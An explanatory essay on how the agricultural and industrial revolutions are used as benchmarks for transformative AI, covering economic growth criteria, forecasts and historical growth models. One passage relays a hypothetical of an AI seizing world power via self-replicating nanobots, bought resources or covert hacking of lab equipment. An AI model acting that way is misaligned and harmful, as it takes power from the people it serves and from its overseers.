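# What the agricultural and industrial revolutions measure as benchmarks for the impact of AI

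## The definition and the two revolutions it names

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The agricultural revolution was the change from foraging to farming, which began about 10,000 BCE. The Industrial Revolution was the change to mechanized, fossil-fueled production, which began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. Grantmakers, AI researchers and economists use the term when they discuss how large the effects of AI could become. The definition doesn't specify which effects to compare, so it is unclear whether a change would qualify if it matched the Industrial Revolution's effect on incomes but had a far smaller effect on population.

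### Karnofsky's two definitions

The wording comes from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization now named Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) prepared readers for the organization's plan to make the risks of AI a major priority. Karnofsky started from a question that its staff asked about every cause: "how many people are affected, and how deeply?" In US policy, that question had led them to consider changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He thought it appropriate to use a larger scale for some causes, by asking whether anything in the cause might compare to the most significant developments in history. He expected the answer to be no for most causes but thought it could be yes for AI. The developments he had in mind were the agricultural and industrial revolutions, both of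 which he believed had brought "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization".

So the comparison began as a way of sorting causes for a funder, and Karnofsky spent little time on the history. In a footnote to an older copy of the post on Open Philanthropy's site, he calls his view of the two revolutions "relatively uncontroversial among people who have studied the matter", but he cites no work there and names no quantity. "How many people" suggests a head count and "how deeply" suggests something about each life, but he does not explain how to measure depth or how to weigh it against numbers. He had used dollars for US policy but does not use them for these larger changes. He comes closest to a measure much later in the post, where he says that each revolution "increased the pace of innovation and growth". He says this to argue that further transitions of this size had become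 more likely, and does not offer it as a test of size.

Karnofsky knew the wording was loose. It "leaves a great deal of room for judgment", he wrote, and he added a more detailed definition. Under the detailed version, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, with no human help, in developing some other technology that then becomes the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
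- AI systems could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over half of total world wages.
- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to drive a transition on that scale itself.

Of the detailed definition's three conditions, only the one about jobs and wages doesn't rely on the historical comparison. Anyone who applies the other two must already know what makes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, which the detailed definition was supposed to clarify. The jobs condition is much more exact, but it concerns what AI could do at a given price, not what happens to the world once AI can do it. If such systems existed but laws or public distrust kept employers from using them, the condition would be met without any transition.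 Conversely, AI that sped up energy research or medicine only in partnership with human scientists might cause an enormous transition and still fail every condition. Karnofsky said that neither definition "strictly implies the other", though he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one.

The short definition also joins the two revolutions with "or", so a transition qualifies if it matches the smaller of them on the chosen measure. Karnofsky probably did not intend this, since he named the pair together as the high points of history, but it follows from his words. The choice of measure can therefore greatly change how large a transition must be.

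Other writers adopted the term and changed its definition. The Alignment Forum's glossary entry *Transformative AI* notes that the Center for the Governance of AI reused Karnofsky's wording in 2018. The entry contrasts "transformative", which describes an AI system's effects, with "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence", which describe what a system can do. It also specifies effects on "humanity's well-being", a narrower reading than the original wording requires. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four definitions. Besides Karnofsky's, they quoted one from Dafoe about "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", one from Horowitz about AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, and one from Zhang and Dafoe that keeps the industrial revolution and drops the agricultural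 one. They found all four somewhat ambiguous and wrote that it was "still unclear" what it would mean for AI to meet the historical comparison.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's remedy was to split the term into three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change one domain in a practically irreversible way, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would do that and also be extreme enough to cause radical changes in the metrics of human progress and well-being. They place the agricultural and industrial revolutions at this level, so what Karnofsky calls transformative is what they call radically transformative. The scheme usefully separates how widely a change spreads from how extreme it is, but it does not settle which metric to use. The metrics they mention range from physical health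 to economic growth, and they give no rule for cases where one metric rises sharply and another stays flat.

### The confusion with a "fourth industrial revolution"

Three years after Karnofsky's post, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019) that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. He partly blamed the popular idea that AI will bring about a "fourth industrial revolution", the title of a book by Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. *Revolution Evolution* (2016), a review in Finance & Development, summarizes Schwab's numbering. The first industrial revolution replaced muscle with mechanical power between 1760 and 1840, the second brought mass production in the late nineteenth and the twentieth centuries, and the third brought mainframes, personal computers and the internet. The fourth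 is the arrival of smart, connected machines.

Schwab expects the fourth industrial revolution to be broader and more significant than the third. Even so, in a numbering like his, industrial revolutions happen every few generations, and one of them includes the personal computer. Muehlhauser was referring to a much larger change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and concluded that the transition just after the first industrial revolution was far larger than anything else on the charts, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars, and the second and third industrial revolutions of the popular scheme.

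Open Philanthropy's own illustration of the benchmark roughly clarifies the intended size, but it covers only the industrial revolution. Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that he left out the agricultural revolution because it mostly came before recorded history, which is a fair reason.

Muehlhauser explains in another footnote that developments within a few decades might "lock in" the full impact of AI, even if that impact arrives later. He compares this to Britain in 1810, when most effects of the Industrial Revolution had not yet happened but may have been all but guaranteed. Karnofsky's verb, "precipitates", also allows for such a delay. An AI system could meet the definition years before its effects appeared in any statistics, and people at the time would have to rely on a forecast to judge whether it did.

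Economists also make the comparison, sometimes in wording that is easy to misread. *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes perhaps the most consequential economic transformation "since the Industrial Revolution", a phrase that would also fit a transformation much smaller than the Industrial Revolution itself.

### The agricultural revolution

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time people lived by hunting and gathering. The earliest known move to farming took place in the Fertile Crescent, which runs from the eastern Mediterranean coast to the upper Euphrates and Tigris. The oldest cereals with physical signs of domestication are 12,000 to 11,000 years old, according to *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies feed themselves. The same study counts at least eleven regions where people domesticated plants or animals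 independently. Counts vary with the criteria, and Lenton and Scheffer (2024), in *Spread of the cycles*, give at least six to ten separate origins of agriculture. In northern China, *Early Neolithic genomes suggest a local origin for millet farmers* describes a site about 11,000 years old with the earliest known charred millet seeds. In Mexico, people domesticated maize about 9,000 years ago, according to *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication*. Farming spread outward from such centers and reached southern Europe about 8,000 years ago and northern Europe about 4,000 years ago, according to Longman and Shaw (2025) in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*.

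In the agricultural revolution, people moved from foraging to farming. Farmers stayed in one place and stored what they grew. The surpluses could feed people who did not farm, which made room for specialized trades. Longman and Shaw also connect surpluses with property, social hierarchy and the growth of villages into towns. Early farmers may not have eaten better than foragers, since Lenton and Scheffer note that early farming often returned fewer calories for the effort. But a field holds far more edible plants than the same area of wild land, so it supports more people. Once a population had outgrown what foraging could feed, it could not go back. The change was gradual, and *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* points out that domestication usually took millennia. Karnofsky's term refers to the beginning of farming, not to later improvements such as the British agricultural revolution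 of the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries or the Green Revolution of the twentieth.

### The Industrial Revolution

Before the eighteenth century, people made goods at home or in small shops, mainly with hand tools. Wood was the chief industrial material, and power came from human and animal muscle, wind and water. This began to change in Britain from about 1760. In *Modern Interpretations of the Industrial Revolution*, Clark (2002) lists significant advances in cotton textiles, iron and steel, mechanical power, shipping, railways and agriculture, and writes that together they more than doubled the overall productivity of the economy. Steam engines burned coal, so manufacturers could use energy stored underground over millions of years instead of relying on each year's growth of wood and fodder. Workers left the land for factory towns. Manchester's population rose sixfold between 1771 and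 1831, and London's grew from about 1 million in 1800 to over 6.5 million in 1900, according to Longman and Shaw. The new methods had reached continental Europe and the United States by about 1840, and much of the rest of the world adopted them later.

The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760 to either 1830, as Muehlhauser does in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, or 1840. Both the dates and the name are open to dispute. Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, reports that a growing number of people consider the Industrial Revolution "a concept too many", partly because the term seems too vague. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that productivity growth in England began in 1600, a century and a half before the conventional start.

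In the narrow sense, "the industrial revolution" means some seventy or eighty years of British history. In the wide sense, it includes the worldwide change that followed, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say explicitly that they use it this way. The comparison with AI only works in the wide sense, because by 1830 Britain had changed remarkably but the world as a whole had changed rather little. The curves in Muehlhauser's charts bend at or after the end of the British period, and most of their rise comes later still.

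### Distinctions that any measurement needs

People disagree about how large the two revolutions were partly because they measure different things and call them by the same name. Three distinctions help clarify this.

A quantity has a level, which is how large it is, and a growth rate, which is the percentage by which it rises each year. At a small, constant growth rate, its doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the yearly percentage. In the 2021 version of their study, Bouscasse and colleagues put English productivity growth at 2% per decade between 1600 and 1800 and at 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. The doubling time therefore fell from about 350 years to about 140. Over a decade, the difference is three percentage points, which hardly anyone would have noticed. Over a century, the slower rate yields a gain of 22% and the faster one a gain of 63%. A change in growth rate therefore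 has little effect on the level at first but a large effect eventually. The level can also rise without a lasting change in the growth rate. An invention that raises output by 10% once, in an economy that grows at 3% a year before and after, is worth about three years of ordinary growth.

"Growth" can refer to total output or output per person, and for most of history the two grew at very different rates. If a country's population doubles from 5 million to 10 million while each person produces as much as before, total output doubles and output per person stays the same. When both population and output per person change, their growth rates roughly add up, so an economy with 1% more people and 2% more output per person is about 3% larger.

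They differed because most past societies were, to a good approximation, Malthusian economies, in which extra output leads to a larger population rather than lasting gains in income per head. The name comes from Thomas Malthus, who set out the argument in 1798. For example, suppose 1,000 people in a valley harvest 1,000 tonnes of grain a year, just enough to keep their number steady. If they dig a canal that raises the harvest to 1,200 tonnes, each person at first has 1.2 tonnes. Better-fed families then raise more children, and the share per person falls as the population grows. Once the population reaches 1,200, the valley's economy is 20% larger than before the canal, but each person is back to one tonne a year.

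Real economies followed this logic loosely. Bouscasse and colleagues find that population swings caused by plague strongly influenced English wages from 1250 to 1870, as Malthus would predict. The earlier version of their paper adds that population affected wages weakly enough for them to stay away from their long-run level for sustained periods. In Lenton and Scheffer's account, the pattern broke during the Industrial Revolution, when technology raised output faster than population grew. Later, parents began to have fewer children and spend more on educating each one, and the link from higher income to more people reversed. Economic historians often treat this break as central to the Industrial Revolution, as in the title of Komlos (2003), *The Industrial Revolution as the Escape from the Malthusian Trap*. In a Malthusian world, even a huge advance mainly increases population, so a benchmark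 based on income per head could miss most of the agricultural revolution.

Finally, whether an event looks unique can depend on whether values are compared by ratio or by absolute difference. The economist J. Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output per head, reported by Muehlhauser in dollars of constant value, move between about 90 and 200 dollars from ancient times to 1800, then rise from 300 in 1850 to 679 in 1900. The top of the pre-industrial range is 2.2 times the bottom, and the 1900 figure is 2.3 times the 1850 figure, so the two movements are nearly the same size by ratio. By difference, they are 110 dollars and 379 dollars. The twentieth-century rise is large by either measure, as output per head reached 6,539 dollars in 2000, almost ten times the 1900 figure. The same choice arises in drawing charts. A linear axis shows equal differences as equal distances, which shrinks everything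 before 1800 to a flat line, while a logarithmic axis shows equal ratios as equal distances, which makes the early ups and downs visible again. Both axes are valid, but a reader who has seen only the linear chart will have a stronger impression of the Industrial Revolution's uniqueness than the ratios alone would give.

Karnofsky's definition is compatible with at least five benchmark measures, that is, five quantities or features by which one could judge a later change to be as large as one of the two revolutions:

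- economic growth, meaning the yearly percentage rise in gross world product, the value of all goods and services that the world produces in a year;
- population, both the number of people alive and the speed at which that number grows;
- energy capture, which is all the energy a society takes in as food, fuel and raw materials, in kilocalories per person per day;
- human well-being, for which researchers rely on stand-ins such as life expectancy and income;
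- way of life, or how people get their food, what work they do and what kind of communities they live in, which has no natural unit at all.

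## The jump in economic growth as the benchmark

AI meets the growth benchmark set by the Industrial Revolution if it multiplies the growth rate of gross world product by a similar factor. AI forecasters usually put that factor at ten, which would raise world economic growth from today's rate of about 3% a year to about 30%.

### Cotra's tenfold criterion

The factor comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy on when transformative AI might arrive. She used the Industrial Revolution as her benchmark and left out the agricultural one. By her figures, gross world product grew at about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. The world economy was growing at 2–3% a year when she wrote, so transformative AI would have to raise growth to 20–30%.

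Cotra added a condition: the software must be able to cause this acceleration if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. Such a system would therefore still count as transformative if governments banned it and growth stayed at 3%. The criterion also requires that AI cause the acceleration, which could be hard to establish if energy and medicine improved at the same time for other reasons. Cotra has called the 30% cut-off arbitrary. In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, she named both revolutions and kept the same factor.

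Her colleague Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined "explosive growth" as more than 30% a year and asked whether it could happen by 2100. He was partly checking Cotra's estimates that the chance of transformative AI was about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. If economics gave strong reasons to expect 3% growth for the rest of the century, those estimates had to be far too high. Davidson found no such reasons and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too.

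An economy that grows at 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). At 3%, doubling takes about 23 years. Ten years of 30% growth multiplies output almost fourteenfold, which would take 89 years at 3%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the phrase "a century in a decade" for a similar compression of progress.

### Which change in growth to match

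The factor of ten depends on the years compared. Cotra's second figure describes the period just after 1850, when most of the world had yet to industrialize. Growth later reached about 3% a year, thirty times her figure for the years before 1700. Thirty is arguably the better factor for the Industrial Revolution in the broad sense. It is also a stricter benchmark than Cotra's, since AI would have to raise growth to 90% a year, which would double the world economy every thirteen months.

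In Davidson's figures, which go back further, annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. If farming caused the first rise, the agricultural revolution also made growth ten times faster, shortening the economy's doubling time from about 2,300 years to about 230. Nearly all of that growth was in population, as expected in Malthusian economies. The data are much weaker for such distant periods than for recent ones, and researchers dispute whether they show separate growth modes, as the economist Robin Hanson proposed, or one smooth acceleration.

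Other ways of matching the Industrial Revolution set a far lower bar. The table below uses Cotra's figures for the first two periods and 3% for current world economic growth.

| What AI has to match | Change in the Industrial Revolution | World growth required | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factor, up to just after 1850 | 0.1% to 1%, tenfold | 30% a year | 2.6 years |
| The factor, up to the twentieth century | 0.1% to 3%, thirtyfold | 90% a year | 1.1 years |
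| The added percentage points, up to just after 1850 | 0.9 points | 3.9% a year | 18 years |
| The added percentage points, up to the twentieth century | 2.9 points | 5.9% a year | 12 years |
| The new rate just after 1850 | 1% | already exceeded | already exceeded |

The world passed 1% growth long ago, so matching the new rate is useless as a benchmark. Requiring AI to add as many percentage points to growth is at least a real test. Cotra notes that most economists consider even 6% growth a year implausible this century.

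Still, the factor is the better choice for most purposes, because growth compounds. An extra 0.9 percentage points cut the world economy's doubling time from about 700 years to about 70. Today the same increase would cut it from 23 years to 18, which would be welcome, but few people would compare it to the industrial revolution.

A factor of ten is too low for the jump in growth of output per head. DeLong's estimates imply growth of about 1.6% a year from 1850 to 1900. Even a steady climb from the bottom to the top of his pre-industrial range, spread over 1,800 years, would have been growth of only 0.04% a year, so the later rate was nearly forty times as fast. But the earlier rate is so close to zero that a small error in it changes the factor enormously. If it were 0.02%, the factor would be about eighty. The increase in percentage points is a more stable comparison, because it is about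 1.6 points in either case. Output per head in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, by Davidson's figures. Adding the same number of points would raise that to about 3.6%, while multiplying it by ten would raise it to 20%.

### The case for using growth

A growth criterion gives people something they can forecast and later check. Cotra could hardly have put a probability on a transition "comparable to" the Industrial Revolution without first deciding what would count as one. Governments already publish growth data, and the data for recent generations are good. On a logarithmic chart, US output per head since 1870 lies close to a straight line. Growth of 20% or 30% a year would be an obvious break from that line.

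The benchmark is also attractive because growth theory suggests how AI could have an effect of this size. In Davidson's account, new ideas raised output, extra output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth therefore sped up as the economy expanded. Falling birth rates broke this loop around 1880, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. AI could restore the loop if it can replace human workers and researchers, because extra output can pay for more AI systems.

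A simplified economy shows why replacing workers matters for growth. Suppose that doubling both machines and workers doubles output. If the number of workers is fixed, doubling only the machines less than doubles output, and each further machine adds less than the one before. Suppose instead that machines can do all the work. An economy with 300 units of machinery produces 100 units of output a year and invests 25 of them in new machinery. Ignoring wear, it grows by 25/300, or 8.3% a year, and it can sustain that rate because machinery and output rise together. If research then doubles what each machine produces, output rises to 200, investment to 50 and growth to 16.7%. In this economy, better technology raises the growth rate, and the extra output can pay for more research.

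Other work on growth reaches similar results. *Hardware and software* (2024), a study of US growth from 1968 to 2019, predicts that full automation would speed up growth roughly tenfold. In his Cold Takes blog post *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky writes that most models imply explosive growth once AI automates both research and the production of goods. He adds that growth would start to accelerate earlier if automation moved faster than it has in the past.

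The theory doesn't show that AI will reach this benchmark, and there are reasons to doubt it. Growth of 30% a year is far outside the historical record, and a few tasks that are hard to automate could hold back all the others. Davidson also points out that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years while growth per head has stayed flat, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, leaves open how strictly governments would regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks would slow production. There is a separate dispute about whether output is the right thing to measure.

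### Objections to output as a measure

Gross world product mostly counts what people pay for. If a free chatbot helps someone who would never have hired a lawyer, that person benefits, but measured output barely changes. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, acknowledge that AI's use within households lies largely outside GDP, and assign it no value in their model.

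Goods that become very cheap can also add little to measured growth, even as people use more of them than ever. Statisticians weight the growth of each good by its share of spending. If computing accounts for 2% of spending and its quantity grows by 50% a year, it adds one percentage point to growth. If its price then falls so far that it accounts for only 0.2% of spending, the same 50% adds a tenth of a point. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), on the blog Crooked Timber, describes the possibility that computing becomes effectively free and its contribution to growth falls to zero.

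The post also describes an alternative that serves as a reply. Digital methods might take over a growing share of all production, and those sectors would then grow at the pace of computing. AI that could replace most human labor would be closer to this case, since people would still pay for most of what it produced. Also, omitting free goods can only make a transformation look smaller than it is, so it gives no reason to doubt a measured growth rate of 30%.

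A more practical difficulty is that growth can come long after the technology that causes it. *What is Funny about Moore's Law?* recounts the economist Robert Solow's remark in the late 1980s that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The historian Paul David looked to the electric dynamo for a precedent, asking whether electricity had also taken a long time to raise productivity. British growth was slow during the Industrial Revolution too, so a growth test applied in 1800 would have found little.

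Cotra's condition about profitable use partly answers this, because it concerns what AI could do once people had adopted it. But nobody can then read the result directly from the statistics. Researchers would instead have to estimate how fast the economy would grow if everyone used the technology, and that estimate is open to most of the disputes that a measured number was supposed to end. Cotra expects growth to pass about 10% on its way to 30%, which would give some warning. If she is wrong, growth figures would be a poor early warning, though they could still measure the eventual size of the change.

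Economic growth also doesn't always reflect a change in who holds power. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* imagined an AI system that takes over the world with self-replicating nanobots. It might first earn half of the world's income and buy what it needs, or it might quietly hack laboratory equipment. The outcome would be the same, but only the first route would show up as growth. In a less extreme case, a government could use AI surveillance to make its rule permanent without increasing economic output. MacAskill and Moorhouse list the concentration of power and the lock-in of values among the main challenges that advanced AI would bring.

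The same gap exists between output and welfare. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues model, US GDP in 2030 is 32% above its path without AI, but total labor income is only 0.5% above its own, so nearly all the gains go to the owners of capital.

Defenders of the growth criterion can reply that output growing at 30% a year would almost certainly upend power and welfare too, so it remains a good sign of a transition. That is a fair defense of growth as a sufficient condition, but it doesn't address cases where power shifts and output stays flat. Covering those cases requires returning to Karnofsky's wider wording and to the judgment that the number was meant to replace.

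### What economists and forecasters expect

Davidson found an expert survey in which the average forecast was that world output per head would grow by 2.1% a year to 2100. Every expert thought it 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. However, he noted that the survey gave its respondents no information about advanced AI.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did ask about advanced AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 "superforecasters" with records of unusually accurate prediction, and 401 members of the public. They asked how fast US GDP would grow on average in 2025–2029 and in 2045–2049. Respondents gave one unconditional forecast and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

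In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. They compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The systems must also be as cheap and reliable as people are today. The researchers reminded respondents that the scenarios described capabilities and that regulation or social norms could delay their use. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. The median growth forecasts were:

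| Group | 2025–2029, no condition | 2045–2049, no condition | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The rapid scenario comes close to meeting Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages. The median economist expects it to lift US growth from 2.4% in 2025 to only 3.5%, a factor of about 1.5. The AI experts' forecast is 5.3%, a factor of 2.2. When asked for a rate that growth had only a 10% chance of exceeding, the AI experts gave a median answer of 9.3%, still less than four times the present rate. The same AI systems could therefore satisfy one part of Karnofsky's detailed definition without coming close to satisfying Cotra's version of the short definition.

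The result reverses if one counts added percentage points rather than the factor. A rise from 2.4% to 3.5% is 1.1 points, slightly more than the 0.9 points in Cotra's figures for the Industrial Revolution, though hers are for the world and these are for one country. Karger and colleagues compare the rapid scenario to the postwar boom, when US growth averaged 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973. Few people would consider that boom comparable to the Industrial Revolution, which is another reason to prefer the factor.

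Economists who expected modest growth mostly cited slow adoption, with electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The forecasts differ mostly because economists disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy. Disagreement about how capable AI will become explains only 5.2% of the variance, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

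The medians also don't show that some experts forecast growth well above 10%. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, to limit the influence of outliers. The sample is also small, even though the team contacted 4,866 experts. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting for experience and region made little difference.

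Published estimates range even more widely than those in the survey. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who see roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI becomes able to broadly replace human labor.

Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, tried to put such differences into one model of the US economy. Their three scenarios differ in how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it and how much it raises productivity on each task. US growth in 2030 is 2.4% in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one, compared with 2% without AI. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these figures and say they are not predictions.

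Even in the extreme scenario, which the paper describes as well beyond any event in history, growth reaches less than eight times the rate without AI. But the model was unlikely to produce a tenfold rise because it stops at 2030, leaves out advances in robotics and omits some of the feedback between research and automation that drives explosive growth in other models. According to the paper, its estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably a lower bound.

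They also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone or alongside a person, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. They didn't ask for a growth forecast, but with the median answers as inputs, the model gave a result close to the substantial scenario, in which GDP in 2030 is about 8% higher than it would be without AI. Opinions varied greatly, and about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it.

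### What AI has added to US output so far

*US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. Spending on AI contributed to the rise, but estimates of its contribution vary with the method used.

One method adds up the categories of spending that grew. Fortune (2025) reported a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Furman cautioned against concluding that the economy would have stood still without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors would have grown more. He guessed that this extra growth might have made up for about half of what the boom contributed.

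The other complication is that spending on imports doesn't directly add to GDP. If a company spends $100 on servers and $75 of that goes to foreign suppliers, investment rises by $100 but net exports fall by $75, so GDP rises directly by only $25. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that AI investment gave a large boost to US demand in 2025 and a smaller one to GDP growth.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to account for both effects. He compared spending on data centers and their equipment with its 2015–2022 trend. Spending rose above the trend in mid-2024, and the excess reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Assuming that 75% of the excess went to imports, he estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3%, and that the buildout and the accompanying stock market boom together had raised it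 by about 0.6%.

The 0.3% is a change in the level of GDP. Spread over the two and a quarter years since mid-2024, it comes to a little over 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. A tenfold acceleration from the US growth rate of 2.4% would add more than 21 points a year, about 160 times as much. An economy growing at 30% a year adds 0.3% to its output in about four days.

Furman's estimate covers building and equipping data centers but leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which the benchmark is mainly about. He sees signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large". In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge the effect on overall productivity to be small so far, and they think the recent pickup in productivity growth probably has older causes. Output per hour rose by roughly 2.5%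 over the year to the first quarter of 2026, but businesses can raise that figure for a while by working their existing staff and equipment harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's broader measure of productivity, which removes this effect, rose by just 0.07% over the same year, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

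## Whether history shows two jumps or one long acceleration

To use the Industrial Revolution as a benchmark for how much AI must raise growth, we have to compare a growth rate from before it with one from after it. This works well if growth was fairly steady in both periods. If growth instead accelerated smoothly for ten thousand years, there is no natural "before" and "after", and choosing dates further apart gives a larger increase.

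The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods of roughly constant exponential growth, each followed by a faster one. Michael Kremer and David Roodman, also economists, instead see hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson modeled world output over the last two million years in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He revised the paper several times, and the figures here come from the May 2000 version.

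Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the series is based on population estimates. It has 54 data points, nearly all from DeLong, who inferred early output per head from how fast population was growing. Hanson replaced DeLong's figures for the period before 10,000 BCE with two newer estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million people some 750,000 years ago. The claim that growth was constant throughout the hunting era therefore depends on a couple of data points. Hanson later called the data on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor" in a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*.

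The early estimates may be even less reliable. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that DeLong based his link between population growth and income on the period from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, when economies were escaping the Malthusian pattern, and applied it to millennia when they were still in it. Roodman also traced the population figure of half a million to its source and found an apparent arithmetic error: the area and population density given there multiply to nearly ten million. Using ten million instead would cut the doubling time over the first 1.25 million years from about 220,000 years to about 126,000.

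Hanson first tried a plain sum of exponentials, in which each term grows at its own constant rate. A fast-growing term can start out too small to make a visible difference, but eventually it outgrows the others, and the whole economy then grows at that term's rate. He needed four terms to fit the data well. Three corresponded to hunting, farming and industry. The fourth had a doubling time of 58 years and no obvious meaning. Hanson thought it was there only because the change from farming to industry was slower than a sum of three terms allows.

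His second version, which he preferred, drops the fourth term and changes how the others combine:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

x is the older mode's output, y is the newer mode's output, and the power a sets how the two interact. When a = 1, total output is x + y. When a is large, total output follows the larger mode, so the switch is abrupt. When a is close to zero, the modes complement each other and the switch is very gradual.

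The growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with weights xᵃ and yᵃ. If the new mode is a tenth the size of the old one, it gets about 9% of the weight in a plain sum. Hanson's fitted power for the change from hunting to farming is 2.4, which gives the new mode 0.4%, so farming would hardly have affected total growth until it was nearly as large as hunting. For the change from farming to industry, the fitted power is 0.094, which gives the new mode 45%. Hanson finds both results sensible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labor, while better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

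| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Began to dominate | Doubling time, preferred version | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| No clear meaning | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions follow the data closely, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%. The best hyperbola Hanson could find had an average error of 10% and went to infinity in 2004. The closer fit is weaker evidence for steps than it looks, because each of his versions ought to fit better when it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has about three.

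### How the endpoints set the size of the jump

In the preferred version of Hanson's model, the doubling time falls from 909 years under farming to 6.3 years under industry, so growth becomes about 144 times as fast. The 6.3-year figure, equivalent to growth of 11.6% a year, is what the fitted curve approaches once the transition to industry is complete. In the model, that transition is half complete in 2020, and the world economy has never grown that fast. The doubling time Hanson actually observed was roughly 15 years, which makes growth about 61 times as fast as under farming. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, his essay for general readers, gives both factors, rounded to sixty and a hundred and fifty.

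Other endpoints are just as easy to defend. By Hanson's figures, world output grew 37-fold from 1900 to 2000, doubling about every 19 years on average. He puts the doubling time in 1750 at around a century, because growth had already sped up a good deal by then.

| Starting point | End point | Growth becomes faster by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Farming mode, 909 years | Fitted industrial mode, 6.3 years | 144 |
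| Farming mode, 909 years | Observed around 2000, 15 years | 61 |
| Farming mode, 909 years | Average for 1900–2000, 19 years | 47 |
| Around 1750, 100 years | Observed around 2000, 15 years | 7 |

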